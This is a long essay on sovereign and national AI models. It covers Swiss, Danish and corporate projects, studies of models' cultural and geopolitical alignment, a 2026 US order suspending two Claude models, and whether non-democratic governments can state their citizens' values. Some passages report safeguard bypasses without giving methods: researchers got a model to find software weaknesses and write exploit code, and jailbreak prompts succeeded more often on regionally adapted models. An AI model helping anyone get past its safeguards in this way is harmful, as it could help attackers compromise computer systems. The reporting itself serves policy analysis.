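In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only some 60,000 people speak. The developers built it on a computer in Lugano, documented the data they used and published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and alter Apertus, whatever their nationality and wherever they live.

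The developers also wrote a charter to guide Apertus's answers to contentious questions, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. A user in Peru had no say in these principles, but she gets them with the model unless she retrains it. That seems tolerable because she chose to download it and can easily use something else.

A model for public services has a different natural boundary. The people to serve are residents, as with most town hall services. About one in ten people living in Denmark is not a Danish citizen. A Polish nurse in Aarhus pays Danish taxes and uses Danish hospitals, so it would be odd to build a tax assistant that worked less well for her than for a Dane.

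A language can also belong to people who dispute the state's right to speak for them. Since 1998, First Nations in Canada have asserted a right to own, control, access and possess data about their communities, according to Yew and colleagues. If the Canadian government trained a model on recordings of Cree elders, it could say that the recordings came from Canadian citizens on Canadian territory. The Cree could reply that earlier governments used the same argument to justify taking other things from them.

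### Writing a nation's values down

A state may want a model to share its views as well as its language. When OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between South Korea and Japan, this conflicted with the position of the South Korean government, which holds the islets and denies that there is any dispute. Yew and colleagues say that the answer spurred Korean efforts to build models of their own. A model that followed the government's line would be taking sides about where the border runs. It would also be misleading, because Japan plainly does claim the islets, whatever one thinks of its claim. (China's government imposes such positions by law, which raises the further question of whether it speaks for its citizens.)

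In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a more open procedure, with Denmark as their example. They build on *Constitutional AI*, a training method in which developers write down a model's principles in ordinary language. The model first learns from answers revised to fit this "constitution". An AI system then judges the model's new answers against the same text, and training reinforces the better ones. Beltoft and colleagues keep this method but ask who should write the constitution. If Denmark does not write one, they argue, a Danish model may adopt the norms of foreign companies, which design their models for use everywhere and are therefore "fully accountable nowhere".

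In their procedure, citizens can propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens decides on these proposals and challenges. The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Most should be settled, including those that protect human rights. An *underdetermined* provision deliberately leaves something open, for example when the laws of two countries conflict and the developers don't yet know where the model will run.

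*Contested* provisions are the most original part of the proposal. Suppose Danes cannot agree on how a public health chatbot should talk about assisted dying. Anyone who wants the provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides recognisable groups rather than a few individuals. If they succeed, the constitution includes both the main wording and the minority's, with equal standing. Courts similarly publish dissenting opinions, as the International Court of Justice did with Judge Koo's in the temple case. Developers can decide later whether the chatbot should present both views, follow the main one or pass the question to a human.

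Recording the minority version in the constitution has an advantage over a vote that leaves only a winner. Miller worried that in a stable electorate the same people might lose every time. If one group's wording keeps appearing as the minority version, anyone who reads the successive constitutions can see it, so the group has evidence for its complaint even though it still loses.

### Malicious citizens and trusted developers

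Beltoft and colleagues used a simulation to test whether hostile citizens could take over the procedure. Nobody has trained a model on the result. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens drawn by lot. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens proposed provisions, each either harmful or harmless. Honest committee members correctly identified which kind a provision was 85 per cent of the time, while malicious ones voted the wrong way 95 per cent of the time. A run succeeded if at least 90 per cent of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless.

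When malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95 per cent of runs succeeded with up to 55 per cent of citizens malicious. When they instead swamped the committee with false claims that harmless provisions were contested, the same success rate held with up to 80 per cent malicious. The paper summarises this as robustness to 50 per cent bad actors among the citizens, provided that 75 per cent of the committee means well.

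Those two percentages are connected because the simulation assumes that none of the 25 developers is malicious. If half of all citizens are malicious, so are about half of the 25 citizens on the committee, which leaves roughly three-quarters of the members honest. Without developers, half the committee would be malicious. Under the paper's assumptions, about 27 of the 50 members would then vote for a typical harmful provision, which is enough to pass it.

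In runs where at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious, a typical constitution was entirely harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats and entirely harmless if they held three-quarters. But citizens with a quarter of the seats can never outvote the developers, and Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this safety deprives citizens of real power.

The simulation therefore shows that trustworthy developers can resist an untrustworthy public, but it does not test whether the public could resist untrustworthy developers. That matters at least as much in a state project, where a government might choose the developers. Even when everyone was honest, the committee could handle only 20 items a round, so a backlog of 465 built up and nearly a quarter of the harmless proposals never made it into the constitution.

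A more basic problem is that every simulated provision is harmful or harmless as a matter of fact. In Beckman's terms, the procedure is an imperfect one, with a right answer to find. This makes sense for a rule about helping people make poison, but less sense for one about whether a chatbot in Derry should say "Northern Ireland" or "the north of Ireland". A unionist and a nationalist might each think the other's wording harmful without either being malicious. The simulation includes genuine disagreements, but it models them as unrelated to harm and does not divide the citizens into groups with different values.

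### All Danes, or everyone affected?

According to Beltoft and colleagues, a state project has "a democratic legitimacy that commercially developed AI cannot claim". They attribute this to its "sovereign context", meaning that a national programme has a clear mandate and serves an explicit public interest. By contrast, they criticise the constitution that the American company Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. They call the current version illegitimate because it justifies itself by its own arguments and reads like an internal company guideline.

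But they also adopt Habermas's standard that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. This is close to the all-affected principle, and it isn't limited to Danes. The engineer in Bangalore is affected if Danish officials use the model to assess her application, though no Danish politician answers to her. The Polish nurse is affected every time she uses a public service. If the constitution's legitimacy requires these people's agreement, a mandate from Danish voters is not enough.

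The sources that Beltoft and colleagues suggest for a first draft make the boundary even less clear. They would start with a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes named the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality as their top values. They would add European Union and Nordic law and the professional ethics of doctors, journalists and social workers. They say this is not "Denmark first", because Danish values are largely Nordic and Danish law is partly European. But a Swede in Malmö shares most of this inheritance and would have no part in the process. A Greenlander, as a Danish citizen, presumably would have a part, although Greenland left the European Community in 1985 and most EU law does not apply there.

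The conflict is milder if one treats agreement by everyone affected as an ideal, as Arrhenius treats the all-affected principle, and the Danish procedure as a practical attempt to approach it. Beltoft and colleagues seem to take a similar view, since they ask that the opinions of representatives of affected people be "genuinely taken into account". On this reading, the Danish state contributes what Song thinks lasting states are good for. It has a budget, courts, elections and an ombudsman, so somebody can correct the model when it goes wrong. These are good reasons for a Danish institution to run the project, but they don't show that its rules are fair to people who cannot vote in Denmark.

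Denmark could narrow this gap with little effort by letting non-citizens propose and contest provisions too. If foreign applicants objected to a visa rule, the text could include their wording beside the main version. Like giving Swiss women the vote, this would not change any borders.

Beltoft and colleagues admit that somebody has to choose the first participants and the first rules before any procedure exists to authorise the choice. The same regress arises in Ireland, but it is less troubling here because the first committee can be replaced and the first draft rewritten. It still means that a "sovereign context" cannot be the whole source of the constitution's legitimacy.

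### Sovereignty for a company

The word "sovereign" can apply to an organisation instead of a country. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines sovereign AI as an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern AI independently. The organisation in the paper is Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and owns a news agency. The boundary here is an institution's, and its staff and customers may be citizens of any country.

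Chen and colleagues built the Thomson models by further training Qwen, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published, for work in law, tax and journalism. They wanted to show that many institutions could do the same. The final training run for the larger Thomson model cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff and reusable research.

They also changed the model's values. A laboratory that Thomson Reuters runs with Imperial College London first made a realigned version of Qwen called Snowdon. On a test of political neutrality, the original Qwen scored 51.5 per cent, Snowdon 85.3 and Thomson 97.3. Chen and colleagues tested their own models, and people disagree about what neutrality requires, but the large change suggests that an institution can replace some of the values in a foreign model without building a new one. Realignment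 at first lowered the score on tests with hostile prompts, from 95.9 for Qwen to 78.8 for Snowdon, but Thomson scored 93.4.

Apertus and Thomson are sovereign in almost opposite ways. The Swiss developers trained their model from scratch, so they know what went into it, and released it for anyone to use. Chen and colleagues control what Thomson does now but concede that they had no control over the data behind Alibaba's Qwen. Belli would presumably be wary of a national system built this way, although Alibaba cannot easily take back weights that people have already downloaded. Neither project has a demos in any ordinary sense, since no electorate chose Thomson's values and most people who may use Apertus have no vote in Switzerland.

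### Do national models resemble their nations?

Supporters of national models usually assume that a model built in a country will understand that country better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, tested this at Seoul National University with ten models, most of them released in 2024. In each of six languages, they gave every model between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. One question asked which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty.

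Two Chinese Qwen models, one large and one small, tied for first place in Chinese with 85 per cent. Elsewhere the home models did worse than the American GPT-4o, which beat South Korea's HyperClovaX by 88 per cent to 72 in Korean and Thailand's Typhoon by 73 to 46 in Thai. Typhoon is a small model, so comparing it with GPT-4o is a little unfair. But Llama 3, the small American model that Typhoon's developers had adapted, scored 47 per cent on the same Thai questions. A Swedish adaptation of Llama 3 for the Nordic languages scored 61 per cent in Norwegian, and the original scored 62. Adapting Llama 3 for these regions therefore did not improve its scores on these questions.

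Training a model domestically can still help. HyperClovaX scored about 15 points more in Korean than the large French and Chinese models did. Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers, only two or three per language, rate the models' answers and stories, and the results were broadly similar. The adapted models were easier to misuse. Prompts designed to get round safeguards worked on Llama 3 about 16 per cent of the time, and two to three times as often on its Thai and Nordic versions.

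All of this measures what a model knows about a country and how natural its answers seem to people there, but not whether it shares their values. An anthropologist may know which gestures offend people in Thailand without minding them herself. To find out whether Typhoon shares Thai values, someone would have to ask it questions from opinion surveys conducted in Thailand and compare its answers with those Thais gave.

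Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, measured the models' opinions and compared them with those of governments. He gave four commercial models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted by divided votes between 1946 and 2025, and asked each model to support, oppose or abstain. He then placed the models on the same line as states, using a standard method from international relations that puts states close together if they vote alike on the most revealing resolutions.

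For the years since 2001, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The three made by American companies, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, were closest to Russia, and the Chinese model, DeepSeek, was closest to France. Chupilkin also looked at 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported. GPT-5 supported 96 per cent of these and DeepSeek 36 per cent.

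These results don't show that GPT-5 has Russian sympathies. When Chupilkin simply counted how often the models and governments agreed, the three American models were closest to China. Every resolution in the sample had passed, and many combine an aim that nearly everyone shares with details that some governments dislike. In 2020, for example, 187 states voted for a resolution on the right to food and two, including the United States, voted against. All four models supported it. Chupilkin had told them to judge the text on its content and not to represent any country, so they may have been endorsing only the general aim of reducing hunger. He also used a single English prompt and took one answer per resolution, and other wordings might give different results.

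His study is still good evidence that one can't infer a model's opinions from its developer's nationality. It is weak evidence about national AI projects, because no state had commissioned any of the four models. Neither study measured how closely any model agrees with the people of its country. Governments often cast UN votes that their citizens have never heard of, and Americans might well side with GPT-5 on the right to food. A model can therefore disagree with a government and agree with its people, or the reverse. For now, there is little evidence that a national model expresses its nation's values.

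### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, for use in defending computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

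Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The government cited national security but did not publish the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to them. Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. It said that several weaker models could do the same, and that the finding did not justify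 recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department had often used private letters under that law to restrict sales of computer chips to particular customers in China, but had never used it for anything as broad as this directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

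Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration since February over military use of its models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. It is hard to judge between these explanations without the letter.

The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to look for and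 deal with security risks. Both models were available again on 1 July.

For those 18 days, the US government's ban applied by citizenship, regardless of where people lived or were located. It covered a French engineer who had lived in Boston for ten years, paying American taxes and obeying American law, but not an American who had lived in Lyon for as long, though the American also lost access when Anthropic switched the models off. The engineer might have been exempt if she was a permanent resident, since export rules usually treat permanent residents much like citizens, but outsiders could not tell whether this order did.

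Nationality is also a crude way to pick out dangerous users, since most foreigners don't know how to attack a computer network and some Americans do. The government could answer that export law was the tool it had. Just Security suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have little choice but to issue one-off private orders like this one. Later that month, CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, which would divide users by whether officials trusted them.

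The June order determined who could use the models it covered but left open whose interests they should serve, so it is not an example of a state reserving AI for its own citizens' values. The government did not claim that Claude should reflect American opinion or give foreigners' interests less weight. As far as anyone has reported, it also did not ask Anthropic to rewrite Claude's constitution. The change Anthropic described was a filter for requests about computer security.

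The episode shows that a government can exclude nearly everyone in the world from a private company's AI system within hours, based only on citizenship and without publishing its reasons. But this restriction was hard to enforce in 2026, because Anthropic could not check the passports and registers in which states record citizenship when somebody typed a question. That may change, because Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case the government restricts other models.

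### Projects that a state directs

In June the US government restricted an AI system that a private company had built. A state could also direct the development of the most capable systems itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb during the Second World War. People have proposed both national and international projects of this kind.

Such a project would depend more on territory than a model like Apertus does. The state would need land for very large data centres, power stations to run them, and laws that let it command the companies involved. It would probably use citizenship to decide whom to trust with the secrets, though even the bomb project relied on British scientists and refugees from Europe. The bomb project also relied on uranium from the Belgian Congo, whose people had no say in it.

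Inherited political boundaries would help a government decide where to build an AI system and whom to hire, but not whose interests the system should take into account. A government that wanted the system to serve only its own citizens would have to justify that separately, and could not do so by citing the data centre's location on its land.

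## Whether a non-democratic government can speak for its citizens' values

Someone who builds an AI system for the people of a country has to find out what those people value, and the obvious way is to ask their government. This seems reasonable for Denmark, but many people would object to asking the Russian or Chinese government, even though Russian and Chinese diplomats speak for their countries at the United Nations.

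A government can speak for its people in three senses. It may be able to *bind* them, so that other countries can hold them to its treaties and debts. It may *represent* them, which requires at least that they gave it the job and can call it to account. Or it may *report* their values accurately, as a good pollster does. A government may do some of these without the others. For example, a widow's solicitor can sign contracts for her, and she can sack him, but he may not know her views on assisted dying. A neighbour may know those views well but have no authority to sell her house.

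### The debts of a usurper

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow the president. He then called an election, stood in it and won by about 61,000 votes to 259. In August 1919 he resigned and left for Europe. The next government restored the old constitution, and in 1920 it cancelled the contracts that Tinoco's government had made with private parties. Britain took up the claims of a bank and an oil company that had lost money as a result. Britain and Costa Rica chose William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, to decide the case.

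Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never headed a real government because he took power in breach of the constitution. Taft (1923), in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims*, replied that by this reasoning no revolution could produce a government. His test was *effective control*, which depended on whether people in the country recognised Tinoco's authority, whether a rival government existed there, and whether Tinoco's government did the ordinary work of governing. Courts had sat, a congress had passed laws, and for two years nobody had seriously contested his rule. Britain and the United States had refused to recognise him, but Taft gave this little weight because the United States had based its refusal on how he had gained power, and Britain had probably followed its lead.

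Costa Rica also claimed that powerful opponents had been unable to remove Tinoco by voting or any other unarmed means. Taft answered that the reasons why Tinoco could govern peacefully were "not important". This is a sensible rule for foreign lenders, who can see who runs the treasury but cannot easily tell whether people obey out of enthusiasm or fear. But because Taft's test does not distinguish acquiescence from silence under threat, effective control is very poor evidence of what people value.

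Taft thought that Costa Ricans had welcomed Tinoco at first. He quoted a hostile official report on the 1917 election: "sad to relate, the country applauded!" By the spring of 1919 Tinoco had lost his popularity and was ruling under martial law. His government was still the government of Costa Rica, but it reflected the people's wishes much less well than before.

Even such a ruler can bind his people only within limits, and Britain lost most of the case. The bank had paid out $200,000 that it must have known would support Tinoco and his brother abroad. Half of this was supposedly an advance of four years' salary and expenses for the brother's post as minister to Italy. Taft held that Costa Rica did not owe the bank this money, although he gave the bank a mortgage that Costa Rica had since obtained on the brother's estate. The oil company's concession failed because Tinoco's own constitution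 required the whole congress to approve its tax exemptions, and only one chamber had done so. If Tinoco had followed the constitution, Costa Ricans might have been bound by his oil contract for fifty years.

### Hired, answerable and well informed

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) explains why the power to bind people is not enough to represent them. Thomas Hobbes held that a representative is someone we have authorised, so whatever he does afterwards counts as our own act. Pitkin objected that on this view nobody could represent people badly. Other theorists held that a representative is someone who must answer to people at the end of his term, but this also leaves out what he should do during it.

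Pitkin herself held that representing people politically means acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to them". A representative does not always have to do what they want, but if he keeps going against their wishes, he owes them a good explanation. The people he represents must also be capable of judging and acting for themselves. Otherwise he is only looking after them, as a trustee looks after a child's money.

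An election helps a government meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. Tinoco held an election, but if Costa Rica's later government was right, voters could not have removed him in a later one. A monarch who listened carefully to his subjects might be more responsive than Tinoco, even though they had not chosen him.

Pitkin also described representing people by resembling them, as a map resembles a coastline. This is closer to reporting their values. A thousand randomly chosen Russians would probably reflect Russian opinion better than the Russian parliament does, though they would have no authority to sign a treaty.

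### Consultation without elections

Rawls offers the best case that a non-democratic government can speak for its citizens. In the book version of *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described *decent hierarchical peoples*, which do not hold elections on the basis of one person, one vote. He argued that liberal peoples should still treat them as equals. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that does not attack its neighbours and respects basic human rights. Only Muslims may hold its highest offices, but it tolerates other religions.

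Kazanistan's rulers consult people through the groups they belong to. Each group has representatives in a body that the government must listen to. The representatives may dissent, and officials must take the dissent seriously and reply conscientiously. Judges and officials must also sincerely believe that the law serves everyone's good. The government can still do something the groups oppose, but it has to explain its decision, and Rawls thought that protests could lead to reforms, for example in the position of women.

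A non-democratic government that consults its citizens might report their values quite well. It would hear from fishermen and religious minorities about matters that never come up in an election campaign. But it would represent its citizens only in part, because they could demand reasons from it but could not remove it.

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls, in tolerating such peoples, sacrifices the interests of individuals within them who reject the hierarchy. The legal theorist Fernando Tesón criticises Rawls for leaving freedom of speech and democratic participation off his list of human rights. Their absence also affects how accurately a government can represent its citizens' values. If a woman may object only through her group, and the group's leaders are men who like things as they are, the government may never hear what she thinks. Rawls saw part of this problem and suggested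 that members of a long-oppressed group should make up most of its representatives. That would help, though someone still has to decide which groups to recognise.

Bhutan in 2005 came fairly close to the ideal. Its king and crown prince took a draft constitution round the country's twenty districts, and many people told them that they would rather have the king than elections. The monarchy introduced elections anyway. But in the early 1990s Bhutan had expelled or frightened away about 100,000 members of its Nepali-speaking minority, and most of them were in refugee camps in Nepal during the consultation. Even if the king correctly understood the people he met, the consultation left out many people whose country Bhutan had been.

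Few non-democratic governments come this close. Rawls's argument shows that a government can speak for a people without elections, but it gives no support to a government that punishes dissent.

### Who may sell a people's oil

If Tinoco's congress had approved the oil concession properly, a man who seized power by force could have sold rights to the oil of half the country. The philosopher Thomas Pogge calls this power the *international resource privilege* in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), and thinks it is wrong that international practice allows it. If thieves overpower the guards of a warehouse and sell the contents, the buyers do not become the rightful owners, but other states treat buyers as owners when a group overpowers a government and sells the country's oil. This practice also makes coups more attractive, because whoever wins can sell the oil.

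Leif Wenar develops the objection in *Blood Oil* (2016). Under both of the main human rights covenants, a country's natural resources belong to its people. Wenar accepts that a government may sell them on the people's behalf, but only if the people can find out about the sale, discuss it, and object without risking severe punishment. People in Equatorial Guinea, whose president took power in a coup in 1979, plainly cannot do this, so Wenar regards companies that buy the country's oil as buying stolen goods.

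The objection to a dictator selling oil does not apply directly to describing values, because the people lose the oil he sells but keep their values even if he misdescribes them. A false description can also be corrected later, and several people can describe the same values at once, whereas only one party can sell a given barrel of oil.

It carries over better when someone uses the government's description to build something. Suppose a foreign company agrees to make an AI system for schools and hospitals in Equatorial Guinea, and takes the government's word for what the people there believe. The system might then tell children for years that their country admires its president. Wenar's conditions seem right here too. If people could not find out what the government had said about them, or could not safely contradict it, the company has no reason to treat the statement as theirs. And if developers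 routinely accepted such statements, they would add to the rewards of seizing power.

The objection is stronger for values than for oil in one respect. A boycott of a dictator's oil may deprive poor people of jobs and medicine, which is a serious argument against it. Refusing to accept a dictator's account of what his people think does them very little harm, and the company can still read the account and compare it with other evidence.

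### Counting opinions without asking for them

Polls appear to give some autocrats strong evidence that their people agree with them, but people who fear the police may not tell a pollster what they think. iStories (2024) reports that monthly polls by the Levada Center that year put approval of Vladimir Putin at 85 to 87 per cent. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* (2020) describes a Harvard survey of more than 31,000 Chinese citizens between 2003 and 2016, in which satisfaction with the government was high and rising.

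A *list experiment* tries to measure support for a leader without anyone having to say whether they support him. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran one in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). Interviewers showed one group a list of three politicians and asked how many they supported, but not which. A second, randomly chosen group saw the same list with Putin added. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Since the lists differed only by Putin, the extra 0.81 suggests that 81 per cent of people supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so Putin's popularity appeared to be real.

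The same researchers repeated the experiment from 2020 to 2022, with about 1,600 people each time, and got a different result. In March 2021, 63 per cent of people said directly that they supported Putin, but two lists gave estimates of 40 and 44 per cent. This gap may overstate hidden opposition, because *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that lists also lowered support for people whom Russians have little reason to lie about. Support fell from 56 per cent to 34 for Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, and from 61 to 39 for Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982.

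In June 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, 84 per cent of respondents said they supported Putin when asked directly, while the estimate from a list was 63 per cent. But Castro's support also fell by 14 points on a similar list, and hardly anyone in Russia pretends to like Castro out of fear. A better explanation for the drop is that people tend to undercount when a list gets longer, which survey researchers call *artificial deflation*. Frye and colleagues conclude, cautiously, that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. They add that without the lists about Castro and Brezhnev, they might have made strong claims that were badly wrong.

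This matters for similar research in China. Hickel's *Support for government in China* summarises several list experiments, most of which put support for the national government or its leaders between about 62 and 77 per cent. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran one of these as two online surveys, in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people in each. In June, 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list method put his support at 65 to 70 per cent. Between 85 and 89 per cent agreed when asked directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over half under the list method. Carter, Carter and Schick treat even these lower figures as upper limits, because some people may have thought that the authorities were watching their answers online.

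The study in China reported no list about somebody like Castro to check for undercounting. If Chinese people undercounted as much as Russians did in March 2021, by 22 points, that would account for most of the gap in support for Xi. But undercounting cannot explain another result. Asked directly, only about 8 per cent of the people who would not join a protest gave fear as the reason. On the lists, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents said fear would keep them away, and undercounting should have lowered that number.

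Careless answers might explain both results, since they can pull high and low figures towards the middle. About half of the Chinese respondents failed a check on how carefully they counted harmless items, but leaving them out made little difference. Many people in China probably hide what they think of the government, but nobody knows how many.

Even if all 94 per cent meant it, their support for Xi would not show that he describes their values correctly. A pensioner in Wuhan might support him because her income has risen, but still want a chatbot to tell her grandson what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Sincere support may also depend on what people think everyone else believes. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) points out that an autocrat may become popular partly because he seems popular, and a government that controls the news can make him seem popular.

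### What a chatbot in China must uphold

China's government sets values for AI systems by regulation rather than relying on surveys. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), anyone who offers such a service to the public in China must adhere to the "core socialist values". Among many other restrictions, the service must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules apply by territory, not citizenship. They protect or restrict a French student in Shanghai as much as her Chinese classmates, but exempt a company that does not serve the public in China.

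The Chinese Communist Party set out twelve core values in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and honesty. These words may fairly describe what Chinese people care about, and many Danes would accept most of them too. But the Party also decides what the words mean, and its definition of "democracy" does not include a vote that could remove it from power.

The government published a draft of the rules in April 2023 and invited comments. The final version was milder, for example in how accurate it required a model's answers to be. This is the sort of responsiveness that Rawls had in mind, but both versions included the requirement to follow the core socialist values.

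A Chinese technical standard from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets a test for AI models. The developer needs a list of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first list and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

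The rules remain in force, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign in which officials removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. The regulator said that companies had tightened their review of training material and answers for chatbots including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. Much of the campaign targeted faked news, impersonation and harm to children, and most Chinese people would probably support that part.

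For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's about 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. They also refused more often than the American models when the questions were in English, which suggests that Chinese training text does not fully explain the difference.

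The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The center is part of a rival government, so its choice of questions warrants some caution. The models also do not follow Beijing on everything, since DeepSeek's positions differ from China's voting record at the UN.

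Neither study compared the models' answers with the opinions of people in China. The official line may well be popular on some subjects. Many Chinese people believe that Taiwan belongs to China, for example, so a model's answer that it does may match their view. But a refusal doesn't convey anyone's view. If a student asks who Liu Xiaobo was and the model's response changes the subject, she learns neither that he won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison nor what other Chinese people think of him.

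### Elected governments report badly too

An elected government's account of its citizens' values should be held to the same standard of accuracy as an autocrat's. In 2024 the Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats in Britain's House of Commons with 34 per cent of the vote. Turnout was about 60 per cent, so only one registered voter in five chose the party that then spoke for Britain. Even those voters did not agree with everything in its manifesto.

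American policy on AI shows how quickly an official account of a nation's values can change. In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems and to advance equity. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in July he told agencies to buy only language models that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Americans' values cannot have changed that much in less than two years. Each president had won an election and could bind the country, but each expressed the values of the coalition that had elected him.

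An elected government may therefore report its people's values no better than Kazanistan's would, and perhaps worse on a subject that divides the parties. Its advantage is that other people can correct it. American newspapers publish polls that contradict the president, his opponents can say he has misdescribed the country, and voters can replace him. His order also applied only to what the government buys, so people who dislike his idea of neutrality can use another model. In China the rule covers every chatbot the public can lawfully use, and someone who publishes a survey showing that the Party is wrong about the people may go to prison.

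This is a difference of degree. An elected government that prosecuted pollsters or closed critical newspapers would lose most of its advantage, even if it kept winning elections.

### The border without the spokesman

A state's border could determine whose values count for an AI project without making the government the one to state them. Similarly, a will that leaves an estate to four children settles who inherits, but it does not entitle the eldest to tell the executor what the other three want.

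Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out people's wishes without going through their governments. If somebody built such a system for the people of China, the extrapolation base would contain about 1.4 billion people, and the Party's leaders would count as a few of them. A less ambitious developer could do something similar by asking a sample of people in China what a chatbot should say, and treating the government's view as one more piece of evidence.

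Distinguishing a country's borders from who speaks for the people inside them also answers the objection that citizens of dictatorships should be left out of an international project because their governments cannot speak for them. A Russian jailed for opposing the war has already lost her say in Russia, and excluding her because of Putin would deny her a say in the project too.

In deciding who belongs to a people, a developer would do better to start from everyone who lives in the territory or was driven out of it than to accept the government's definition. Myanmar does not count most Rohingya as citizens, so a developer who used its official register would exclude them too.

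It is much harder to find out what citizens of non-democratic states value. According to China Leadership Monitor, scholars have surveyed political attitudes in China since the 1980s and still do, though the political climate has tightened under Xi. List experiments protect respondents but give very imprecise estimates. In January 2015, one with about 1,600 respondents in Russia put support for Putin at 81 per cent, but the true figure could reasonably have been anywhere from 70 to 91. That is precise enough to tell whether most people support one leader, but nobody could write hundreds of rules for a chatbot this way.

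Most questions about values are safe to answer. People in China can say fairly freely how children should treat their elderly parents, or whether a doctor should tell a patient that she is dying. A developer could ask about these subjects directly and use the indirect methods only for the few where people are punished for honest answers.

Even an honest answer on those subjects may be less informative than it seems. Someone who has never been able to read about 1989 cannot say what she would think of it if she had. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to correct for such gaps in knowledge, but no existing method does so reliably. Emigrants know more and can speak more freely, but they are not typical of the people who stayed, and some keep quiet to protect relatives at home. Where a developer cannot learn what people think without endangering them, the honest course is to mark the question as unanswered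 rather than let the government answer for them.

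## Whether serving only one's own citizens is still acceptable when AI affects everyone

How far a boundary entitles people to put themselves first depends on what they do inside it. A town may spend its taxes on a park that nobody in the next valley will visit, but if it dams a river inside the same boundary, it must also consider the farmers downstream.

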